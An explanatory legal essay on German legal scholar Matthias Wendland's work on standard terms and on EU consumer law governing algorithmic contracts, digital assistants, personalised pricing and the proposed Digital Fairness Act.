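# Matthias Wendland on consumer protection in automated decision-making and algorithmic contracting

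## Who Matthias Wendland is and what he has written on algorithms and contracts

Matthias Wendland is a German legal scholar who holds the chair of Civil Law and the Law of Digital Transformation at the University of Oldenburg. He works on the law of artificial intelligence and the law of standard terms, which one party drafts in advance for many contracts and does not negotiate. Both subjects matter to consumers because shops, lenders and platforms now use software to decide what customers see, what they pay and whether they get a contract.

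Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide something about a person with little or no human involvement. An algorithmic contract is one in which software sets the terms, or concludes or performs the contract for at least one party. The two often overlap, as when a bank's software grants a small loan without a clerk.

Wendland appears to have published nothing specifically on profiling, manipulation, personalised prices or automated decisions about consumers. The University of Oldenburg's list of his articles has no such title, though its newest entries date from 2023. The closest is a one-page piece from 2021 in *Law@Graz*, with a title about whether a "dictatorship of the algorithms" is looming. His views on these subjects therefore mostly have to be inferred from his work on related questions, and some of those inferences are safer than others.

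### From Munich to Oldenburg

Wendland studied law in Berlin and Leuven, took a master's degree at Harvard and worked as a court mediator in Massachusetts, according to the University of Oldenburg's *Prof Dr Matthias Wendland LL.M. (Harvard)*. He received his doctorate from the University of Munich in 2015 for a thesis on mediation and civil procedure. In 2016 he completed his habilitation there, the second, larger thesis that German universities traditionally expect of a future professor. It examined how freedom of contract relates to fairness in contracts, and what that means for content review, in which a court examines whether a standard term is fair enough to bind the other party.

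In the preface to his dissertation, Wendland explains that his second thesis applies the dissertation's procedural approach to contract law and uses it to develop the contract model of Walter Schmidt-Rimpler, a twentieth-century jurist who held that the process of reaching agreement tends to produce a fair result. This interest in how people come to agree, as well as in what they agree on, is the part of his background most obviously relevant to contracts between a person and a program, though he was not writing about programs.

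By the first half of 2021, he had joined the University of Graz in Austria as Professor of Law and Business Innovation, a post shared by the law faculty and the faculty of social and economic sciences. In *innovativ und verbindend*, a University of Graz interview about the new post, he described his main research interests there as the law of artificial intelligence, liability for algorithms and legal tech (software that does legal work). His chair was later given a name closer to this research. *Should artificial intelligence decide?*, a podcast from the European university alliance Arqus, introduces him as holder of the Chair of Business Law, Artificial Intelligence Law and Data Protection Law.

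He was still in Graz in January 2022 and later moved to Oldenburg. There he heads the master's programme in information law and a Digital Transformation Lab, where researchers develop AI applications and test them legally as well as technically. The University of Oldenburg's page *Vice-President for Digitalisation* lists him in that office as of September 2026.

### Contract and consumer law

The habilitation thesis appeared in print as *Vertragsfreiheit und Vertragsgerechtigkeit* (2019) ("Freedom of Contract and Contractual Justice"), at 1,055 pages. Wendland examines whether a party's consent still justifies a contract when that party had little real freedom to refuse. A review of the book in a leading private-law journal, *Matthias Wendland* (2021), describes the tension between freedom and fairness as a basic problem of private law. Wendland's test case is standard terms between businesses,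 so applying the book to consumers extends it, though the extension looks natural because a consumer usually has less bargaining power than a company.

Wendland's commentaries deal more directly with consumers. A German legal commentary explains a statute section by section, and judges and practising lawyers use it in their work. Wendland writes for Staudinger, a many-volume commentary on the German Civil Code (the BGB). The 2025 edition of his commentary on content review gives particular attention to the rules on digital consumer contracts in sections 327 and following, according to the University of Oldenburg's *Chair of Civil Law and the Law of Digital Transformation*. These rules took effect on 1 January 2022 and put the EU's Digital Content Directive into German law, as Salehian (2022) explains. A second Staudinger text covers clauses on the choice of law and of court in cross-border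 contracts, which can determine where a customer has to sue. Wendland is also one of the nine editors of *Staudinger BGB Anh zu §§ 305-310* (2025), a volume on standard terms in important types of contract.

He contributed the chapter on standard terms to *Eckpfeiler des Zivilrechts* ("Cornerstones of Civil Law"), a survey by Baldus, Hartmann and colleagues. Beate Gsell wrote the book's chapter on consumer protection. This division is a fair guide to Wendland's expertise, as he approaches consumer protection through standard terms.

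He wrote a three-part series for students in the journal *Jura* (2018–2019) on how to work through a case about standard terms. The first part covers whether a clause counts as a standard term, the second whether it became part of the contract and how to interpret it, and the third content review and the consequences when a clause fails. This order also matters for algorithmic contracts, because a clause that doesn't count as a standard term never reaches the ordinary fairness test.

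Wendland has also written on EU digital contract law. Two articles from 2016, in the journals *EuZW* and *GPR*, deal with the European Commission's proposals on contracts for digital content and on online sales. The title of the second, "GEK 2.0?", alludes to the Common European Sales Law, an earlier Commission plan that failed. By 2019 the EU had adopted the directive on digital content. That year, Wendland treated it as a building block of a digital contract law for Europe in "Sonderprivatrecht für Digitale Güter" ("Special Private Law for Digital Goods"), a forty-page article in the comparative-law journal *ZVglRWiss*. He also contributed a chapter to *Digital Single Market* (Weller and Wendland 2019) on how contracts for digital content fit German law's existing contract types.

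Metzger (2019), in *Verträge über digitale Inhalte und digitale Dienstleistungen*, describes the directive as covering a largely new area for legislation and cites Wendland's description of it as "revolutionary". Metzger explains that before it, the law regulated contracts for apps, streaming, search engines and social media only marginally, so consumer protection was underdeveloped.

### The law of artificial intelligence

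Wendland has produced less on artificial intelligence, and much of it consists of interviews and short statements that his universities published. These show his general position but seldom his full argument.

In the 2021 interview, Wendland put the question of liability first, with medicine as his main example. He sees the black-box effect as the obstacle, since it is hard to trace how an AI system reached its output and therefore hard to prove fault or causation. He counters it with explainable AI, methods that show which inputs or features led a system to its output. He also asks whether company managers may base business decisions on AI forecasts, and whether they may even have to.

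That last question shows whom he usually has in mind. In the University of Graz's *schlaue regeln*, from 2021, AI helps chief executives, supervisory boards and politicians, who risk becoming liable when a forecast nobody could check turns out wrong. Wendland argues there that AI can never replace human rationality. It can only prepare decisions, and it must be able to give the factors behind its recommendation. A consumer, by contrast, is the person the decision is about. The demand for reasons applies fairly easily to consumer cases. Limiting software to preparing decisions is harder, because a large online shop could not put a human behind every order.

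Wendland makes a more general point in the University of Graz's *Soll Künstliche Intelligenz entscheiden?* (January 2022). He observes that algorithmic processes increasingly replace human decisions, while legal, economic and political action presupposes human responsibility, individual autonomy and rationality. Private autonomy is also the foundation of contract law, so this observation connects his two fields as closely as any of his short statements. In a University of Graz podcast, he compares AI to human intuition, which is apt for a system that gives a judgement without the reasoning behind it.

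His main academic text in this group is a chapter on certifying software that makes forecasts for businesses, which he wrote with Anne Polzer and Stefan Thalmann for *Smart Regulation* (Wendland, Eisenberger and Niemann, 2023). Certification is a formal check by a qualified body that an AI system meets stated requirements. In Oldenburg, he is working with international partners on a "360-degree" certification procedure for AI systems that covers automated decisions by both public authorities and companies.

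### One online purchase, from data to complaint

Suppose a customer wants to buy a phone on instalments from an online shop and opens a free photo-storage account to go with it.

While the customer browses, the shop records the device, the location and earlier purchases, and uses software to infer, for example, that the customer is in a hurry or seldom compares prices. This is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits or behaviour. The storage account costs no money, but its provider collects data for advertising. Metzger explains that under the Digital Content Directive a consumer who provides personal data has the same contractual claims as one who pays, unless the provider uses the data only to perform the contract or to meet legal duties. Metzger thinks the directive's final text can also cover data that the provider collects without the consumer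 actively providing it, such as browsing history, as long as the two have a contract, which is a question for national law.

Software then prepares the offer. It ranks the phones, decides which one appears first and may add a countdown or a note that few are left. The customer can't tell what the offer would look like to somebody else. Lawyers and economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a contract knows much more than the other about facts that matter to it. Sellers have always had this kind of advantage, mainly because they knew more about the goods, but profiling also gives them knowledge of the buyer.

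*Künftig Hinweispflicht bei Personalized Pricing*, by the law firm CMS, gives the example of a customer who hesitates over a phone, returns a few days later and finds it 50 euros cheaper. It points out that other customers may not see the same new price. A personalised price is one that a seller sets for a consumer or group using data about them, while a dynamic price follows supply and demand. The two look identical on the screen. Wiedemann's *Rechtliche Implikationen Profiling-basierter Preispersonalisierung* uses a narrower definition, in which the seller adapts the price to what the individual customer is willing to pay. Wiedemann also found that, contrary to widespread belief, such prices were still extremely rare. If that holds, public worry exceeds the evidence more at the pricing stage than at any other.

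To order, the customer ticks a box to accept the shop's standard terms, probably without reading them. The shop's software confirms the order without an employee looking at it, which makes this an algorithmic contract. It would also be one if a person had confirmed the sale and software later carried it out, for instance by locking the phone after a missed instalment. The standard terms matter particularly for digital services. Metzger notes that supplying digital content is a mass business and that the provider's duties follow in practice mainly from its own terms of use.

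A scoring program that refuses credit for the instalment plan within seconds is a simple example of automated decision-making. Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Hartmann and Kriebel (2021) reproduce, protects people from decisions that software makes alone, whether or not it profiles them, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly serious way. Hartmann and Kriebel say the provision aims to keep people from being at the mercy of an opaque technical process whose assumptions and standards they cannot follow, but they consider its scope doubtful.

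Suppose the customer pays in full instead, the phone breaks and a chatbot refuses the refund. The customer can sue or turn to a conciliation body, which tries to settle consumer disputes out of court. In an article on Germany's new law on consumer dispute resolution, Wendland (2016) warned that consumers with valid claims could end up with unfavourable compromises, in effect trading their rights for a quick settlement, because the law did not require conciliators to have legal training and because the situation itself puts pressure on people to agree. A shop's software that offers 30 euros now as the alternative to weeks of correspondence may well exert the same pressure, but that is an inference from his argument, which was about a procedure run by humans.

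The table sets the main EU rules beside the work of Wendland's that comes nearest to each stage.

| Stage | Main EU law | Nearest work by Wendland |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | GDPR: a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. ePrivacy Directive: most tracking cookies need consent. | Articles on the Digital Content Directive, which covers services that consumers "pay" for with data |
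| Offer | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive: no misleading or aggressive selling. Digital Services Act: no deceptive design on online platforms. | None |
| Price | Consumer Rights Directive: an online seller must disclose that it personalised a price by automated decision-making. | None |
| Terms | Unfair Contract Terms Directive: unfair terms that the parties did not negotiate do not bind the consumer. | Habilitation book (on business contracts), Staudinger commentaries, *Jura* series |
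| Decision | GDPR, Article 22: limits on decisions by software alone. AI Act: special duties for high-risk systems, including most credit scoring of individuals. | Statements on liability and explainable AI, certification chapter (mostly on decisions by companies and doctors) |
| Complaint | Sale of Goods Directive: remedies for faulty goods. Directive on consumer alternative dispute resolution: access to out-of-court settlement. | 2016 article on consumer conciliation |

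## Fair contract terms when software makes the contract

A customer who ticks the box beside a shop's standard terms has agreed to them, even without reading them. Wendland opens *Vertragsfreiheit und Vertragsgerechtigkeit* with the old legal maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, which holds that a person who consents suffers no wrong, and argues that it doesn't settle much. He points out that no ancient author wrote it in that form, and that the Roman passage behind it concerned insults to a person's honour, not injustice in general.

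Wendland mainly objects that consent doesn't prove that a bargain is fair or that the person was free to refuse it. German law already releases people from contracts on both grounds, and his examples include several parts of consumer law, such as the rules on distance selling.

### Why consent may not secure a fair bargain

Wendland starts from Schmidt-Rimpler's theory, in which each party resists terms that would harm it, so a contract that both accept is probably tolerable for both, and a court has little reason to check it. The theory only works if both parties can resist.

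Wendland thinks it needs updating in light of research on negotiation and behavioural economics, which studies the systematic errors people make in decisions. He draws on the Harvard model, in which negotiators explain what they need and look for a deal that serves both sides, instead of trading demands. He combines this with the golden rule, under which each party owes the other the consideration it expects for itself, and so has to look at the deal from the other side. In this model, a contract exists so that both people can pursue their own aims through a fair, freely chosen settlement. He sums up the relation between the two principles as "freedom in justice".

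Content review applies where the process of making a contract typically fails. Wendland distinguishes economic weakness, psychological or intellectual weakness, and what he calls situational inferiority, which comes from the way the contract is made. He bases his case for reviewing standard terms on situational inferiority, since the other party can only take or leave them. His examples include car parks and railway tickets, where a law professor has no more say over the terms than anyone else.

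Economists justify the review of contract terms differently. Reading and negotiating the terms of a small purchase takes more effort than it is worth, so customers sensibly don't bother, and competition then does little to improve the terms. Wendland considers this explanation incomplete because, unlike his own, it can't account for review of contracts valuable enough to be worth reading carefully.

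The book's test case is contracts between businesses, which take up about 300 pages. A separate section on consumer protection runs to about eleven. Critics complain that Germany's Federal Court of Justice judges terms between companies almost as strictly as terms for consumers. Wendland defends the court, arguing that a company can also be situationally inferior. If a company handed a finished text may need protection, it is fairly safe to infer that a person at an online checkout may need it too.

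### What the reviewer objected to

Phillip Hellwege, a law professor at Augsburg, reviewed the book in *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis* in 2021. He praised the half on standard terms without reservation but found much of the half on contract theory unconvincing.

Hellwege mainly objected that Wendland moved from facts to norms without an argument. Research may well show that cooperative negotiators reach more efficient deals, but it doesn't follow that the law must treat cooperative negotiation as the only proper way to contract. Schmidt-Rimpler could at least say that the German Civil Code assumes parties who bargain. Hellwege found no comparable proof that the Code contains Wendland's model, and he thought the general clauses on good faith and immoral contracts were too weak a basis for it.

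Hellwege also thought the model would subject too many contracts to review. Wendland supports it with the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, the highest of which requires people to exchange perspectives fully. Only 5 per cent of the American adults Kohlberg studied reached that stage. Hellwege calculated that if a sound contract needs two such people, about 0.25 per cent of contracts would qualify, and courts would have to review nearly all the rest. He therefore questioned singling out standard terms. Schmidt-Rimpler wanted to keep truly negotiated contracts free from review, and Hellwege saw a danger in a theory that makes freedom of contract serve justice, however anyone defines justice.

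These are serious objections to the golden-rule model. They matter less when the book is applied to consumers, because that relies only on the narrower point that people can't bargain over a text they can't change. Hellwege himself could not connect the two halves of the book, and the half on standard terms doesn't depend on the other.

### How the fairness test works

The main European law on this subject for consumers is the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, which Germany applies through the content-review rules in its Civil Code. These rules could apply, for example, to a clause in the phone shop's terms that lets software lock the phone as soon as the customer misses an instalment.

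A court first asks whether the parties individually negotiated the clause. A clause was not individually negotiated if the shop drafted it in advance and the customer therefore had no influence on its substance. A shop that claims to have individually negotiated a standard term has to prove it.

The court then asks whether the clause, contrary to good faith, causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and duties, to the consumer's detriment. Under *Aziz* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case decided by the EU's Court of Justice, the national court assesses imbalance by comparing the consumer's position under the clause with the position under the law that would apply without it. It assesses good faith by asking whether a seller dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the clause in individual negotiations. The good-faith test requires the seller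 to take the consumer's point of view, much as Wendland's golden rule does, although the Court of Justice developed it without his theory.

A clause allowing an instant lock would probably fail content review. Without the clause, the seller would normally have to demand payment and set a deadline, and would need a court's help to take the phone away. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice struck down a similar clause that let a company renting out electric car batteries block recharging remotely after it ended the contract. Customers would have had to go to court to regain the use of their cars. So content review already applies to contracts that software performs.

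Under the directive, a court may not review whether the price is adequate for what the consumer gets, or how the contract defines its main subject matter, as long as the wording is plain and intelligible. Germany's Civil Code has a similar rule. The Court of Justice reads "plain and intelligible" strictly. In *Kásler* (2014), a case about a foreign-currency loan, it held that consumers must be able to work out the economic consequences as well as follow the grammar.

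For algorithmic contracts, this exception is the directive's largest gap. If software quotes one customer 650 euros and another 600, and each sees their price clearly, the fairness test doesn't cover the difference, so any protection against personalised prices has to come from other rules. However, the Court of Justice does allow review of clauses that let the seller change the price later, so a subscription that allowed software to raise the monthly fee at will would have to pass the fairness test.

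An unfair clause does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract continues if it can stand without the clause. The customer keeps the phone and still owes the instalments, while the seller has only the ordinary legal remedies. National courts may not make the clause milder, because if they could, a trader would risk little by trying the harshest version first.

### A clause written for one customer

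This law developed around printed forms that were the same for everyone. Lombardi, in *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts*, describes how artificial intelligence now allows businesses to draft, personalise and enforce consumer contracts at scale, with little human involvement. If the shop's software gives a customer who seldom complains less time to return goods than others, has the customer negotiated that term, given that it depends on the customer's own behaviour?

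A clause that software tailors to a customer's data is almost certainly not individually negotiated, because the directive requires the customer to have influenced its substance, and only the customer's data did so. It should make no difference that the software wrote the clause a second before displaying it, since the customer still received a finished text.

German law has an additional difficulty because it defines standard terms as terms drafted for many contracts, but the Civil Code largely solves this for consumers. Under section 310(3), the fairness test also covers a pre-drafted clause that the trader intends to use only once, if the consumer could not influence it because it was pre-drafted. Wendland's reasoning supports the same result, because situational inferiority depends on who can change the text. Personalisation may even deepen that inferiority, because the seller then knows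 more about the customer than a printed form would reflect.

The court must also consider the circumstances in which the parties made the contract. These could include the seller's reason for choosing a particular clause for a particular person, if the customer can discover it, which is doubtful. A consumer association can find an unfair clause much more easily when a million customers have the same one than when each customer has a different one.

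A chatbot that bargains is a harder case. If it offers a longer guarantee for a higher price and changes its offer when the customer objects, the parties may well have negotiated that term. A choice between two ready-made packages seems less likely to count as negotiation.

### Digital products and their own rules

A customer's photo-storage account falls under sections 327 and following of the Civil Code, the rules on digital products that Wendland's 2025 commentary covers. When a provider tries to use its standard terms to lower the quality it owes, these rules apply alongside content review, which tests whether standard terms are fair.

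Here, the digital rules are stricter than the fairness test. A provider that wants to supply less than customers can normally expect, for example by leaving out security updates, must tell the consumer specifically about this before the contract. The two must also agree on it expressly and separately, so a sentence in the standard terms isn't enough. The provider can't rely on any agreement that departs from these rules to the consumer's disadvantage, unless the parties make it after the consumer has reported the problem. A court therefore doesn't have to decide whether such a clause is fair.

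The rules also limit later changes, which is important for software that providers keep updating. Unless a change is needed to keep a continuing service in conformity with the contract, the provider may make it only if the contract allows it for a valid reason, it costs the consumer nothing extra, and the provider clearly informs the consumer. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the consumer can usually end the contract. Content review remains useful for clauses these rules don't cover, such as one on how the consumer must give notice.

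### Who is bound when software concludes the contract

When only the shop uses software, the shop can't escape a sale by saying that no employee saw the order. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2012, in a case about an online flight booking, that the company using a computer system makes the declaration, not the system itself.

It is less obvious what should happen when the customer uses software to do the buying. Busch (2025), in *Consumer Law for AI Agents*, calls such a buyer a "Custobot" and asks whether EU consumer law is ready for it. The most detailed proposals on the question are the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, and Busch is one of their lead authors. The institute is an independent body that drafts model laws for Europe. Wendland does not appear to have contributed to the proposals, since the project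 page does not list him among the contributors.

The project began with the European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), an interim report that distinguishes two contracts. In one, a supplier provides the consumer with a digital assistant, such as one built into a coffee machine that reorders pods. In the other, the assistant buys from a trader. The report attributes everything the assistant does to the consumer, who is therefore bound by the purchase. In return, the consumer must be able to set the assistant's limits, stop a purchase before it becomes binding and switch the assistant off.

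If a digital assistant orders 400 packs of coffee instead of four, the purchase would still count as the consumer's under the 2023 proposals, subject to national rules on mistake. The consumer would have to claim against the assistant's supplier for a defective product, which the report concedes could be hard in practice.

The trader must still provide the information that consumer law requires, even to an assistant that could find it on its own, because the Court of Justice has held that a person's actual knowledge doesn't affect their status as a consumer. If the assistant fills in something the trader left out, authorities could still penalise the trader, but the consumer may be unable to show that the omission caused a loss.

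The European Law Institute found the Unfair Contract Terms Directive nearly ready for purchases made through digital assistants and suggested limited changes. Traders would have to supply their terms in machine-readable form as well as in plain language, and a clause banning digital assistants would join the list of terms presumed unfair. The Institute also recognised that assistants might one day negotiate terms, which could then fall outside the directive. It suggested letting consumers challenge even those terms, with the negotiation as one factor in the assessment.

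That goes further than Wendland's theory requires. If the assistant can get the trader to change its terms, the customer is no longer situationally inferior in his sense, and the case for review is weaker. The institute's answer is still more practical for now, because a court would struggle to tell real bargaining between two programs from an exchange whose outcome the trader had fixed in advance.

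The institute adopted its full model rules in April 2025. They comprise 25 articles, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), and are proposals to legislators. The rule on runaway purchases has changed. Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's acts to the consumer when the assistant departs from what one could reasonably expect, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). The consumer with 400 packs of coffee would then have a defence against the trader as well as a claim against the supplier.

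This protects consumers better but burdens others. At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether it was fair to traders, who deal with an assistant they did not choose, and warned that some of the liability rules could discourage suppliers from innovating. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, welcomed the legal certainty but thought some obligations were too rigid. Tang's first point is strongest when an order looks ordinary to the trader. It is weaker when a household orders 400 packs, because the trader then has some reason to check the order.

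Legislators may not take up much of this soon. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) recommends that the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act concentrate on filling gaps and simplifying existing law. The European Law Institute is working with the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, on ready-made clauses for businesses and consumers. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* gives March 2027 as the project's end date. A trader that put those clauses into its consumer contracts would be using standard terms, which a court could review like any others.

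## Profiling, manipulation and personalised prices under EU law

Content review doesn't cover clearly stated prices, so any limits on personalised prices have to come from elsewhere in EU law. Whether personalised prices are harmful is partly an economic question, because some buyers pay more than they would under a uniform price, while others can buy something they couldn't afford at that price.

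### How a seller estimates what a customer will pay

Economists call the most that a person would pay for something their willingness to pay. A seller that knew this figure exactly could charge it to every customer. Esposito and Grochowski (2025), in *Algorithmic Price Personalization*, the introduction to a legal handbook, expect that sellers will be unable to do this for the foreseeable future because they lack the data and the analytical power. Existing systems instead sort customers into groups, for example by age, income or location, and estimate each group's willingness to pay. The groups will probably get smaller over time.

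To make the estimate, the seller records who bought at which price and who left without buying. Software looks for features that distinguish buyers from non-buyers, then predicts how likely customers with those features are to buy at a given price.

Suppose a product costs the seller 80 euros. Among customers who compare prices carefully, 60 per cent would buy at 110 euros and 30 per cent at 130. The seller can expect to earn 18 euros per visitor at 110 (60 per cent of 30 euros) and 15 euros at 130 (30 per cent of 50). Among customers in a hurry, 90 per cent would buy at 110 and 70 per cent at 130, so the expected earnings are 27 and 35 euros. Software that can tell the groups apart will quote 110 to the careful customers and 130 to the hurried ones.

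Personalised pricing based on profiling widens the information asymmetry between sellers and customers in two ways. Profiling gives the seller an estimate of the most a customer would pay, while the seller's own costs stay hidden. A personalised price also tells the customer little about what other people pay. Individual prices are older than price tags and may have been more common than standard prices for much of history, but a seller haggling at a market stall doesn't know the buyer's limit.

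### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a seller has no competitors, a unit cost of 80 euros and two possible buyers, Anna and Ben. The seller knows the highest price each would pay.

If Anna values the product at 130 euros and Ben at 110, the seller's most profitable single price is 110. Both buy, and the seller earns 60 euros, 30 from each. At 130, only Anna would buy, and the seller would earn 50. At the single price of 110, Anna pays 20 euros less than the product is worth to her. With personalised prices, the seller charges her 130 and Ben 110, and earns 80. Both still get the product, but the 20 euros Anna would have gained go to the seller.

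Suppose Anna values the product at 200 euros and Ben still values it at 110. A single price of 110 would again earn the seller 60, but a price of 200 earns 120 from Anna alone, so the seller chooses 200 and Ben does not buy. With personalised prices, Ben can buy at 110, Anna still pays 200, and the seller earns 150.

This is the best economic argument for personalised prices, but Ben gains less from them than it first appears. He pays exactly what the product is worth to him, so the extra 30 euros go to the seller. In practice he might do a little better, because a seller who overestimates his limit loses the sale and so has a reason to quote slightly less.

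Competition changes the result more. If another shop sells the same product for 100 euros, a seller can charge Anna 200 only if she doesn't compare prices. A seller with competitors therefore gains most from knowing which customers don't compare prices, and those customers aren't necessarily rich.

### How common personalised prices are in Europe

The most detailed European evidence comes from a market study that the European Commission published in 2018. Mystery shoppers visited 160 online shops in eight EU countries and searched for flights, hotel rooms, sports shoes and televisions. They compared the offers they saw when the sites had access to data about them with those they saw when the sites did not. Prices for identical products differed in only 6 per cent of comparisons, and the median difference was below 1.6 per cent, which would be less than ten euros on a 600-euro phone.

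In *Who is Fiddling with Prices?*, Iordanou and colleagues (2017) reported on a tool that let about a thousand people check a shop's price through one another's browsers. Over several months, they found several shops that showed different prices to people in the same country. They concluded that the shops were testing prices on random visitors rather than using personal data.

These studies are eight and nine years old, so they offer little evidence of what shops can do with today's AI. They also looked at prices on web pages, but a seller can personalise just as well by sending some customers a discount code. More recent scholars disagree about how common personalised prices are. *Beyond the Price Tag* (2025), a chapter in the same handbook, finds no evidence of wide use in the EU, which fits Wiedemann's view that such prices are extremely rare. Esposito and Grochowski, by contrast, consider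 algorithmic pricing commonplace in many sectors. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since they count prices for groups and personalised discounts, but they also look beyond Europe.

According to Esposito and Grochowski, studies consistently find that customers strongly dislike algorithmic pricing, and fear of a backlash may be one reason companies hold back from using it.

Other forms of influence are much better documented. In the Commission's 2018 study, 61 per cent of the shops personalised the order in which they ranked offers. A shop can use ranking to steer a customer towards a more expensive phone without changing any prices. Dark patterns, designs that push or trick people into choices, are even more common. A study the Commission published in 2022 found at least one on 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps, according to *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital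 practices will benefit consumers* (2026) by BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations.

### One personalised offer under current law

Suppose a customer's phone has just broken. An online shop's software infers from recent searches that the customer needs a new one quickly, and quotes 650 euros where most visitors see 600. It also displays a ten-minute countdown, although the price won't change when it ends.

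Since May 2022, Article 6(1)(ea) of the Consumer Rights Directive has required a shop to tell customers, before they enter a contract, if it personalised the price using automated decision-making. This duty covers prices set for categories of consumers but not dynamic prices.

A single general sentence is enough to comply, however. The shop doesn't have to say which data it used, how the software works, or whether the customer is paying more than others. Customers who get a personal discount can see the same notice as those who pay a personal surcharge. The duty doesn't cover personalised rankings or passenger transport, including airline tickets.

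Authorities have used consumer law to get more than this. In 2024, after talks with the Commission and national consumer authorities, the dating app Tinder agreed to tell users when a discount was personalised and why they were getting it. It also committed not to set prices by age without saying so clearly in advance.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers how the shop sells. The countdown is the easiest part to assess, because the directive's blacklist includes false claims that an offer will last only a very short time. Advertising 650 euros as a special low price for this customer would also be misleading. The higher price alone is probably lawful, since the directive leaves traders free to set their prices as long as they inform customers properly.

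The customer could also argue that the shop exploited an emergency. The directive bans aggressive practices, including undue influence that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made. One factor is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A broken phone is hardly that grave, but someone booking a hotel room near a dying parent would have a better case.

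The "average consumer" in this test is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, which is a demanding standard for someone facing software that has profiled them. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice softened the standard by accepting that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions. The customer must still show that the practice was likely to change the decision, which is difficult without knowing what other people saw.

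The EU's AI Act contains two bans that seem more directly relevant to the problem. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, but only to systems that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

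Paying 50 euros too much for a phone is unlikely to meet that threshold, and being in a hurry is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. The bans are more likely to cover software that picks out people in severe financial trouble and steers them into ruinous loans. So if the phone shop drops the countdown and displays the general notice, its surcharge is probably legal, unless the shop broke data-protection law when building the profile.

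### Disclosure, a standard price or a ban

The mildest reform would make the notice more useful. The law could require sellers to show the price that a visitor without a profile would see, or to name the main factors behind the quote. EU law already has a similar rule for advertising. Online platforms must give users meaningful information about the main parameters that determine who sees an advert, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains. A customer who read "650 euros, 600 without personalisation" would know enough to go elsewhere, and sellers could still offer Ben his lower price. Such notices would also give researchers evidence they now lack about how common personalised pricing is.

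But many customers would ignore the notice, and others would have no better offer elsewhere. If software sets every price individually, the seller may not have a standard price to show. Wendland's account of fair contracts suggests a similar doubt, though this is an inference because he has not applied it to prices. On his account, a customer who knows that a price is personalised would still be situationally inferior if they could only take it or leave it. That supports giving customers a real alternative, but it doesn't show that personalised prices should be illegal.

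A right to buy at a non-personalised price would go further. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommends that apps and websites not personalise content by default and that consumers be able to opt in easily to personalised offers. Customers could then avoid personalisation without understanding the software or changing a setting.

The default matters because few people change settings. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, makes this point about addictive design, where the Commission wants companies to provide an off switch. She compares the switch to cookie banners, which companies made difficult to navigate. Companies could make opting out of personalised prices difficult too.

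Sellers could also adapt to a right to the standard price by raising that price. If Anna values the product at 130 euros and Ben at 110, the seller can set the standard price at 130 and send Ben a personal discount of 20 euros. The standard price is then no better for Anna than her personalised one. The right protects her only if competition, or the seller's fear that a high advertised price will deter customers, keeps the standard price down.

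The same problem affects the most prominent proposal for a ban. BEUC wants to stop companies from basing prices on tracking or profiling, except to reduce them. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, also wants to ban surcharges based on such data. These bans would let Ben keep his discount, but a seller could replace a surcharge for Anna with a discount for everyone else. A complete ban would close that loophole, but it would also keep Ben from buying the product whenever Anna values it at 200 euros.

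Meineck also supports a ban because personalised prices feed an advertising industry that gathers data on everyone to judge their purchasing power. This argument doesn't depend on whether a particular customer pays more. A ban would be difficult to enforce because an authority would have to show that a price difference came from a profile rather than random testing or a change in demand.

If personalised prices are as rare as the older studies suggest, a ban would cost honest sellers little but also save consumers little. A duty to show the standard price looks like the better first step, because it would help some customers immediately and show whether a ban is worth its costs.

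### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a narrower ban in its *Digital Fairness Act*. The act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add new rules on dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation.

Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process extra data to find out, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A breach would automatically count as an unfair practice, so nobody would have to prove that it distorted the consumer's decision. The reform package would let the Commission fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide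 turnover for certain large cross-border infringements.

Most adults would gain nothing from Article 13. As Meineck points out, a company could still charge people more because they look wealthy. It could even charge a vulnerable person more if it didn't know with enough certainty that they were vulnerable. That may reward sellers for not looking too closely, but a seller that has already profiled someone will find it harder to claim it didn't know, especially if it set the price using a label like "fragile senior", which BEUC gives as an example of the labels companies attach to people.

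Much will depend on who counts as vulnerable. The draft refers to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, but leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough against personalised prices. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can also change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer such states. Ordinary tiredness or a broken phone would probably not be grave enough under the draft's wording.

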